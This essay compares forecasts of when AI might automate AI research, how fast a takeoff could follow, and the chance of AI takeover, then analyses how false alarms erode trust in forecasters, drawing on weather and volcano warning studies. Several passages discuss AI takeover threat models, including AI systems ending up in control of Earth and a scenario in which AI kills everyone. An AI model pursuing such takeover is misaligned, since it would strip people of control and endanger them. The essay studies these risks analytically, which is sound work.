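Paul Christiano's estimate drew attention because he had long argued for gradual change. He used to run AI safety at the US government's AI institute and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he gives his forecasts as a private citizen.

In a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development continues on its current course and nobody slows it. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano also used that description in the interview, but he gave the number for superintelligence. Since no AI had yet automated AI research, superintelligence within a year would need both an early start and a sharp takeoff, so his figure is effectively a joint estimate.

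His reasons, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, were METR's finding and how well AI systems had recently performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. He also thinks that ten years of AI progress could happen in one year.

He developed the comparison with mathematics that month in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to BetaKit (2026), he argued that AI-driven advances in mathematics in October had surpassed the previous decade's progress, and asked what would happen if machine learning changed in the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

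The comparison is good evidence that AI can change the pace of a research field very suddenly. It is weaker evidence that the same will happen to AI research next, because mathematics depends mainly on thought and a computer can check many proofs, while a new training method has to be tried on real chips. Under Davidson's moderate view of the compute limit, there could be a surge in mathematics but not an equally large one in machine learning.

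### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the same question

Two forecasters have given probabilities for nearly the same joint event. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has helped to estimate returns to research, discussed it with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50%, and Erdil around 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years, which is slightly lower and covers a slightly longer period.

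Erdil's main doubt is whether the software feedback loop would last through many tenfold improvements, long enough to compress something like ten years of progress into six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that it would.

Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that it may otherwise happen in 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and AI to quickly overcome weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do. To put more than 50% on both automation arriving in time and a large acceleration following it, he would have to be quite confident of each. For example, if he put 70% on a large acceleration after automation, he would need to put more than 71% on automation arriving in time.

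Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed that their probabilities weren't very far apart. That seems right for most practical purposes. Even a government that took Erdil's lower figure seriously would be preparing for an event with at least a one in ten chance of happening within three years.

Kokotajlo and Erdil look much further apart when you compare their dates. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil seems to see a modest chance of an explosion in the next few years and a long wait otherwise, and his median doesn't show that early chance.

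### Forecasts of only a date or only a speed

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility, and he warns against plans that fail if it takes longer. He expects rapid progress after a Superhuman AI Researcher, but gives no probability for how long a takeoff would last.

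In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the probability of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. These estimates also cover only when this might happen, not how fast AI would improve afterward. AI could build its own successors without human help and still take years to reach superintelligence if each were only slightly better than the last.

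Scott Alexander gives separate probabilities for the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which he wrote before METR's study. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that AI will take less than a year to go from AGI to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and a 50% chance that it will take less than four years.

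If these estimates were independent, the probability of AGI by 2027 followed by superhuman AI within a year would be 25% × 25%, or about 6%. They probably aren't. Alexander gives recursive self-improvement as a reason to expect earlier AGI and a shorter gap, and a compute shortage as a reason to expect later AGI and a longer gap. If the gap were less than a year in half of the cases where AGI arrives by 2027, the joint probability would be 12.5%.

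He also estimates the time between AGI and an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year, giving a 25% chance that it is less than two years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. His takeoff is therefore much slower measured by new technology than by intelligence. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, so none of these numbers should carry much weight on its own.

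Patel gives no probability for his own prediction. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he adds that AI that is good at machine-learning research will compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into a single year. He clearly expects both an early date and a fast takeoff, but "I expect" could mean 55% or 95%.

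### Why the chance of takeover is a different number

Discussions of AI risk often mix these forecasts with estimates of how likely AI is to take control or kill everyone. Neither can be used in place of the other, because a takeover requires an AI that is able and inclined to take over, and people who fail to stop it.

In his lectures, Christiano said there is a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at something like a coin flip if companies develop AI as quickly and easily as they can. By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He stressed that nobody can derive the number from a model or historical comparison, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

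He told Patel that the risk of takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. The 10% includes the possibility that developers slow down, while his one in three for superintelligence assumes they don't, so dividing the first by the second doesn't show that superintelligence would have a 30% chance of taking over.

Someone can also expect very fast progress and no catastrophe, so a low estimate of doom doesn't imply a long timeline. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews Prakash Narayanan, a podcaster who expects recursive self-improvement within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He thinks competition and the need for someone to pay for every data centre will keep any single AI from taking control.

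### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

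Assuming that AGI will arrive makes the experts' dates earlier. They give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives at all, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Together, these imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts' overall median must be later than that.

Forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI much sooner. In July 2026 their median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The harder milestone requires the system to pass a robotics test by assembling a model car, so the 2032 date isn't a forecast of automated AI research either.

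None of these medians covers how long a takeoff would last. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study on METR's site, separates the date from the speed more carefully. If trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. The study cites economic models on the separate question of whether automation would then compress many years of progress into months. If a panel gave its probability of a rapid acceleration by a fixed date, outsiders could compare that joint estimate with Kokotajlo's and Erdil's.

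The table sorts the main estimates by what they measure.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Assumption | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | None stated | Over 50% | Both |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Software intelligence explosion within three years | None stated | 10–20% | Both |
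| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | Current course, no slowing | About 33% | Both, in effect |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | Nearly both |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | None stated | Somewhat under 50% | Date |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people by the end of 2028 | None stated | About 60% | Date |
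| Alexander, before METR's study | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034 | None stated | 50% | Date |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI by 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | 50% | Date |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system by October 2032 | None stated | 50% | Date |
| Alexander, before METR's study | From AGI to AI beyond top geniuses in under a year | AGI exists | 25% | Speed |
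| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Over ten years of AI progress in one year | AI has automated its own research | About 20% | Speed |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% | Takeover |

### What the sceptics doubt

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text lacks a working model of the physical world. That month the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. He has complained for years that neural networks fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data.

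Both arguments are mainly about timing, and they count more against TED-AI than against an AI that does machine-learning research by known methods. They give little evidence about how sharp a takeoff would be once someone found a better approach.

In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that AGI was about ten years away. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that by December new coding agents had changed Karpathy's view of what was happening to programming. His October forecast is therefore a poor guide to what he thinks now, although someone can be amazed by coding agents and still expect AGI to take a decade.

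The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed objection to the November forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. AI succeeds 80% of the time at real research tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's benchmark from the capability index gives task lengths 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

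Part of that gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task. If the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and its own maintainers also applied at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth could soon close even a large gap. Doubling every four months would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months.

But he also finds that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. If that continues, no fixed correction will make the forecasts accurate. However, the period is short, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves. That would hide some of the progress, because sixteen minutes of interpreting a strange result counts the same as sixteen minutes of routine coding.

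Naam's figures are compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled, because an AI that handles many short tasks under human direction could speed up a company a great deal. But the figures make it harder to believe that people can soon leave the process altogether, since somebody still has to divide the research into short tasks and notice when one has gone wrong.

He also doubts how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He argues that some of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the redactions make the disagreement hard for outsiders to settle.

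Patel replies to a related objection, that AI is still bad at most real jobs. He agrees, but thinks this matters less for AI research because progress there is unusually easy to measure. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A critic, Cindy Wu, answers that most of the work is in choosing a measure that AI can't cheat on.

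Patel points out that improvements in data have come largely from better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This makes it more plausible that progress in a narrow field could spread to others. But it doesn't show that AI could judge which improvements are real without human help, and Naam's evidence is strongest on that question.

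### Why the medians lie decades apart

The experts' median of 2050 and Kokotajlo's expectation of 2027 differ partly because they are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's date is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs to excel at one occupation, while the experts' date is for the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, which has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. People who expect a sharp takeoff think the second will soon follow the first, while those who expect a slow takeoff could put decades between them.

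The estimates also depend on their conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows development, whereas a panel forecasting actual dates has to allow for regulation, war and voluntary pauses. If there were an even chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out superintelligence within a year, Christiano's one in three would become one in six, even if his view of the technology stayed the same.

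The groups also attract different people. Forecasters usually join a project like AI Futures because they already take a near date seriously. Superforecasters earn their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, where it is usually right to expect little change. That habit misleads them when the world is less stable. Working at an AI company doesn't always mean having an early forecast. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and his median is 2040.

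Some of the panels' answers are old. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR's report changed the minds of experts who had expected recursive self-improvement to take longer. Others had shortened their timelines earlier in the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes its author's shift to several coding models in a row that exceeded expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

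But timing can't account for most of the difference. METR's study moved Lifland's median by about three years, and a similar shift would still leave the panel's median in the 2040s.

Comparing medians can also exaggerate a disagreement. One forecaster might give a 20% chance to automated research and a sharp takeoff before 2029, as Erdil roughly does, and otherwise expect slow progress that adds 1.5 percentage points a year to the chance that AGI has arrived. That forecaster reaches 50% in 2049, almost exactly the panel's median. A second forecaster who gives the early scenario 55% and agrees about everything else has a median before 2029. A difference of 35 percentage points about the next few years therefore puts their medians about twenty years apart.

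The panel's published medians don't reveal whether its members think this way. Its probability for the next three years would be far more informative.

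## What it costs to give a warning that does not come true

Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 can be checked within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, so a lack of AGI won't count against them for more than two decades. If nothing dramatic has happened by January 2028, Kokotajlo will look wrong and the experts sensible, regardless of who judged the evidence better.

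Experts who predicted later dates would look wrong if AI took over AI research next year. But in the scenarios that worry people most, few would have the time or inclination to compare forecasts. Someone who warns of a near date therefore loses credibility if the warning is wrong, but can't count on gaining any if it is right. That is a reason to keep an early estimate private or to state a later one.

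A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody substantially slows development, but they also urge companies to pause or slow down. If companies did so, the forecast would go untested, but critics could still cite an uneventful 2027 as evidence that it was wrong.

### The crying-wolf argument

In 2023 prominent scientists and chief executives signed warnings about extinction from AI, and political leaders promised to look into the danger. That year, one researcher who shared the concern argued that the campaign might have succeeded too early, because the public was hearing that the danger was imminent. The researcher thought AI that could threaten human survival was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty.

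On that view, by 2028 AI has brought its ordinary benefits and some of its ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. Politicians who staked their reputations on the warnings are embarrassed. People remember the scare as a false alarm, as many of them remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that warned of economic collapse. But the risk is only then becoming acute, and the leaders whose support matters most have learned to ignore it. The researcher advised saying openly that nobody knows the date, that it could well be more than a decade off, and that the work has to start now because it will take a long time and the date could be sooner.

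Some readers replied that even if the danger were twenty or thirty years away, AI would be so impressive by 2033 that few people would think anyone had cried wolf. The researcher called this a strong counter-argument. Others were less sure, because years of useful and apparently harmless AI could make the public trust its own experience over the warnings.

So far the reply has held up well. In November 2026 Mother Jones wrote that the theory behind the warnings had gained credence that year, citing AI's superhuman mathematics and an attack by AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. It added that some former sceptics had partly changed their minds. The warnings of 2023 don't seem to have led people to ignore those of 2026, though most of the dates by which predictions could prove wrong are still ahead.

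A 2025 version of the argument, aimed at scenarios like *AI 2027*, was that if life looks much the same in 2028, people who were frightened by such scenarios should calm down and stop relying on whatever brought them to their attention. This would test the process that makes some forecasts famous more than the forecasters themselves. *AI 2027* had its own website with animations and a YouTube video about it, while forecasts with later dates had nothing comparable.

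Another critic in the same discussion doubted that most people can do much with a 10% chance of disaster. They round it to "it won't happen" or "it will". Those who round up come to expect a scenario that was meant as a serious possibility. When it fails to happen, people use the failure to dismiss other warnings, including ones the scenario's writers consider more likely.

The critic also asked whether the authors had really believed in 2027 or had picked a date near enough to scare people. Kokotajlo answered that he had thought the timeline was that short. By mid-2025 he gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said twelve months before. His answer addresses the suspicion that he exaggerated, but people can still round an honest probability up to a firm prediction and then count it as a failure when the date passes.

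### How the dates of *AI 2027* moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) are a good test case because they published their changes of mind. They presented the scenario in *AI 2027* as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. When they began writing, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because it was still the single most likely year and changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work.

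The most likely year can come well before the median, because AI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive many decades from now. A detailed story also tends to put events too early, because its writers include the steps they can foresee and leave out the delays they can't. Someone who expects a project to take six months may well list steps that add up to four months.

AI 2027 said in a footnote on its front page that its authors' median estimates were somewhat later than 2027, and Kokotajlo said the same in interviews. That wasn't enough, so in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the main text explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been only the most likely year.

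The milestones changed as well as the dates:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

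The Guardian reported the move to later dates in January 2026, and news outlets elsewhere in Europe retold the story. They wrote that the group now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. The headlines went further. In Romania, Antena 3 announced that the end was coming later and that AI would no longer destroy the world soon (*Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). In Croatia, tportal asked whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed (*AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*), and Večernji list said that a leading expert had extended the deadline for humanity's possible destruction (*Vodeći stručnjak za umjetnu inteligenciju produljio rok mogućeg uništenja čovječanstva*).

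No one had set such a deadline for 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s, and all three articles say that the new forecast gives no date for that. They also say that the authors had called 2027 the most likely year, not a certainty. The text of the articles was fair, but many people read only the headline.

The articles also repeated Gary Marcus's description of the scenario as a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that many other people had moved their dates later over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was. Kokotajlo's own comment, as Antena 3 quotes it, was much milder than the headlines. He said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his group's timelines, which had been longer than 2027 from the start, were now a little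 longer.

Three months later the AI Futures Project moved its dates for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, noting in a subtitle that it had promised to update in both directions. It had also found that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a pace that would still produce an Automated Coder in 2028. By November, METR's study had estimated that AI was contributing more to the pace of progress than it did at that point in the scenario. On that one measure, the forecast now looked too late, although the press had treated it as too early in January.

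The press took the November forecasts seriously. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Mother Jones covered the forecasts most carefully. It quoted Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra's most alarmed statements, but added that a disaster by May remained an outlier view. It wrote that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

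Mother Jones also cautioned that the people giving these warnings are a small, closely connected group (Cotra and Christiano are married). It reported new counterevidence from OpenAI, which found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to the one behind METR's estimate, so part of Anthropic's acceleration may be specific to Anthropic.

Kokotajlo's public summary was less careful than his group's forecast, but most people will remember the summary and never see the forecast's range. He wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", while the forecast gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 and assumed no deliberate slowdown.

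Mowshowitz thought that many forecasters were making up for earlier complacency. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he asks why anyone needed METR's staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. If he's right, people changed their forecasts too little before November, and critics should also count the late dates predicted in January as misses.

### How much trust a miss should cost

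Mowshowitz predicts in thezvi that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will call everyone who took the possibility seriously "discredited" and use this to dismiss all concern about AI safety. He thinks a few are already preparing to do so, partly to scare people out of giving warnings. He accepts that the forecasters should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the statistician Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 US election. Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure of Clinton.

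Probability theory can turn this comparison into a number. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally. One gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research in 2027, and the other gives 5%. If it doesn't happen, the first forecaster had given 70% to the actual outcome and the second had given 95%. The odds between them should change by the ratio of those figures:

0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74

Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research in 2027 while the second gives 5%. If it doesn't happen, the reader's trust shifts to 42 to 58, so the first forecaster loses a little standing. If it does happen, the first forecaster will have given it six times the probability that the second did (0.30/0.05), and the reader's trust shifts to 86 to 14 in the first forecaster's favor.

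The loss of trust rises steeply as the warning becomes more confident. The table shows the share of your trust that the first forecaster should end up with if you trusted both equally at first and the second always says 5%.

| First forecaster said | Share if it doesn't happen | Share if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

Mowshowitz's comparison with Silver is therefore fair to someone who gave 2027 a real chance, but too generous to someone who said the event would probably happen. If the AI Futures Project's 35–65% forecast for TED-AI missed and nobody had slowed development, 41% of the trust would remain at the low end of that range and 27% at the high end.

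Repeated misses count against a forecaster. If one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance every year for five years, a rival gives it 5%, and it never happens, a reader who began with equal confidence in both should now put the chance that the first is right at 18%. But a list of dates that passed without incident isn't enough to show that someone forecast badly. As thezvi points out, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who keeps updating will usually see events happen later than the earliest median they ever gave, so a critic who remembers only that earliest date will find a miss in most honest records.

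The same arithmetic shows why near-term forecasters stand to lose trust even if their probabilities are right. If the chance is 30%, as the first forecaster says, their share of trust rises on average from 50% to about 55%, because the large gain in the unlikely case outweighs the small loss in the likely one. But if nobody would be tracking forecasters' records after an intelligence explosion, they would get no benefit from the gain and would still face the fall to 42% if the explosion didn't happen.

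The calculation treats the outcome as a yes or no, so it ignores the evidence from near misses. If AI were doing 90% of AI research at the end of 2027, the forecaster who said 30% would have missed, but would have understood the situation better than one who thought little was happening. Grading a scenario by its pace, as the AI Futures Project did, gives that forecaster partial credit.

If 2027 passes without the predicted takeoff, people should doubt that AI research is easy to automate. But they would have learned almost nothing about whether a superintelligence, once built, would be safe, so the missed forecast would not be a good reason to dismiss that danger.

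### How audiences respond to false alarms

Tornado warnings offer evidence of how real audiences, who don't apply Bayes' rule, react to false alarms. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with higher and lower shares of false alarms, holding other factors constant. Where this share was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit from earlier warnings, so the weather service couldn't save lives simply by warning more often.

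Surveys are more reassuring. *Cry Wolf Effect?* combines four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States with records of false alarms in their counties, and it disputes that false alarms make the public complacent. The survey and casualty findings may be compatible, because people who say they would take shelter may still do so a few minutes later than before. The casualty figures reflect behaviour in real tornadoes, but areas with many false alarms could differ from other areas in ways the analysis missed.

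Experiments can rule that out. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc 2014) describes some in which students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. An unsalted freeze cost about six times as much as salting, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of a freeze was above 17%. A computerised adviser that applied this rule recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature fell below freezing on 17 of them.

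The other 25 recommendations were false alarms, but the advice was still well worth taking. Following it meant paying for salt 42 times and avoiding losses equal to the cost of about 100 saltings. On average, the students stopped following it after three nights.

In another version of the experiment, LeClerc gave some students the mathematics behind the rule and others a story about its long-run benefits. Neither group trusted the advice more or made better decisions than students who got the advice alone. Adding the probability of a freeze to the advice improved students' decisions and protected their trust when the forecasts were poor. But when students saw a run of bad forecasts first, good ones later didn't restore their trust.

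LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) then tested false alarms directly with the same task. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the 354 participants showed a moderate crying-wolf effect and were more likely to trust and follow a warning that came with a probability.

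The format of a forecast also affects how people judge an expert after a surprise. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) had 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist said that the lava was "unlikely" to reach a certain distance, that it had a 20% likelihood of doing so, or both, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, then rated them again after being told that the lava had gone that far.

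The expert lost credibility in every group, although a 20% event should happen one time in five. The loss was smallest when the expert had given only the number, and largest when they had given only the word "unlikely". Putting "unlikely" before the number reduced credibility significantly more than giving the number alone. The word may do more damage because people treat it as if it meant 0%. In earlier experiments, people asked to finish a sentence about what is "unlikely" tended to choose something that had never happened. In two further experiments, Jenkins and colleagues found that a range such as 10–30% preserved credibility as well as a single figure did.

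Participants in the volcano study were judging someone who had played down an event that then occurred. In the AI debate, that describes people who call automated research before 2029 "unlikely" better than it describes Kokotajlo. Those people have most to gain from replacing "unlikely" with a number. Numbers would plausibly also protect someone whose warning does not come true, as the road-salting experiments suggest, but the volcano study didn't test this.

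Failing to warn can bring an institution more criticism than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares two cases. Observers later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although no eruption followed. The authorities in Colombia still face criticism for failing to warn people near Nevado del Ruiz. The paper concludes that people stop complying with alerts mainly when they see them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing.

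None of this research applies neatly to AI. A town can learn how often its adviser is right because it sees many freezing nights, but a society gets at most a handful of forecasts of an intelligence explosion before one of them is true. With so few forecasts to judge by, a single famous miss could damage trust much more than it should. But people can see AI improving in the meantime, which gives them a reason to keep listening that they don't have after a tornado warning on a clear day.

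### Giving the whole distribution

Toby Ord's remedy, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is for everyone to spread their probability over a long period instead of naming a year. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much, and most of them are too uncertain themselves, to do otherwise. He uses Kokotajlo as an example. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

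Ord thinks a policymaker should take away from this that it could happen next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside even that range. Summarizing this as "four years" would be wrong, because most people would hear it as three to five. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

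Ord says that forecasters who name a year may mean it as a median, but most people think they can complain if nothing has happened by then. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, since so many outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a precise prediction. He adds that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the date they like best. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, for example, still has to plan for the possibility that it will.

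A whole probability distribution is hard to explain in conversation. One reader told Ord that his friends would need an hour to understand it. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another suggestion was to give the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. Both are much better than giving a single year, and research on warnings supports the second because it gives numerical probabilities.

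A broad forecast is safer for the forecaster partly because it is harder to refute. If someone gives 10% to next year and 10% to the period after 2050, almost no arrival date would prove them wrong. Their probabilities have to be checked against outcomes over many years and many questions. The probabilities can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 implied a 10–27% chance that AI would match top experts before 2028, and by November his group put it at 35–65%. Readers who had seen only his median would have thought he had changed his mind completely, although his distribution had never ruled out 2027.

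Ryan Greenblatt accepts the case for a broad distribution but thinks most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on the early part. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He considers early scenarios more dangerous, and fewer people are preparing for them. They are also easier to plan for, because less will have changed by the time they arrive. Work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if automation comes late, and he thinks the reverse is less often true.

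Ord agrees that society as a whole should prepare more for transformative AI arriving early than the probability alone would suggest. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond insuring against an early date and begun to bet on one. New research fields, organisations and books take years to have an effect. He thinks there is only about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book that takes that long to have an effect would keep most of its expected value.

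Greenblatt's advice is about what to work on, so it doesn't conflict with Ord's advice about what to say. But if most researchers spend their time preparing for the next two or three years, outsiders will conclude that they expect something to happen then. A researcher who gives that outcome 25% can correct the impression only by stating the number as well. If nothing happens, a listener who had trusted this researcher and a rival who said 5% equally should lower the researcher's share of that trust only from 50% to 44%.

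## Why people shade their estimates toward those of their peers

A researcher who tells colleagues that AI will probably automate AI research by 2028 may lose credibility the same day, if those colleagues conclude that only a crank would say so. A missed date, by contrast, hurts a forecaster's credibility only after the date has passed. The immediate loss depends on how far the estimate is from what colleagues, funders or editors already think, not on whether the forecast later proves right. The researcher can therefore reduce it by giving an estimate closer to theirs.

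Saying that AGI is near can damage a person's credibility even with an unprejudiced audience. Suppose a funder gives a 5% chance that AGI is near and thinks half of all grant applicants are competent. Competent applicants judge correctly 90% of the time whether AGI is near, and the others guess at random. By Bayes' rule, an applicant who says "near" lowers the funder's confidence in their competence from 50% to 22%, while one who says "far" raises it to 63%. If the funder gave a 40% chance that AGI is near, saying "near" would lower that confidence only to 46%. The loss of credibility comes almost entirely from what the funder already believed about AGI, so it can nearly disappear when opinion shifts.

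### How disreputable the subject was

Yudkowsky describes the older climate firsthand in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He attended a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. Two equally famous panellists stayed quiet. Yudkowsky asked from the audience for the least impressive thing that the panel was very confident AI couldn't do within two years.

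After a silence, two people answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a computer can work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about AGI hadn't come from any model of progress, and that its members had been saying what was socially desirable in order to dampen hype.

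That may be right, but an awkward silence is weak evidence. Someone can have good reasons to think AGI is decades away without having considered specific tasks such as unloading a dishwasher. Yudkowsky also doesn't report what the two quiet panellists believed, and he had spent years defending the unpopular view himself.

He says the subject became more respectable partly because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk's tweets about it, and public support from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. But the stigma remained. A few years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote that people with timelines under 15 years often didn't say so in public, and that the public considered short timelines crazier than long ones.

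By late 2026 much of this had changed. Anthropic had publicly predicted AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027 and had discussed AI-driven acceleration in a document for investors. Shortly after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. Anthropic and Christiano would have been unlikely to say these things if such forecasts still made people look like cranks to those whose good opinion they needed.

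The change is uneven, though. A professor whose colleagues share the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 may still hesitate to say 2028. Among people who expect automated research next year, conformity pushes estimates earlier, so someone who privately expects it in 2045 has a reason to say 2035.

### The smoke-filled room

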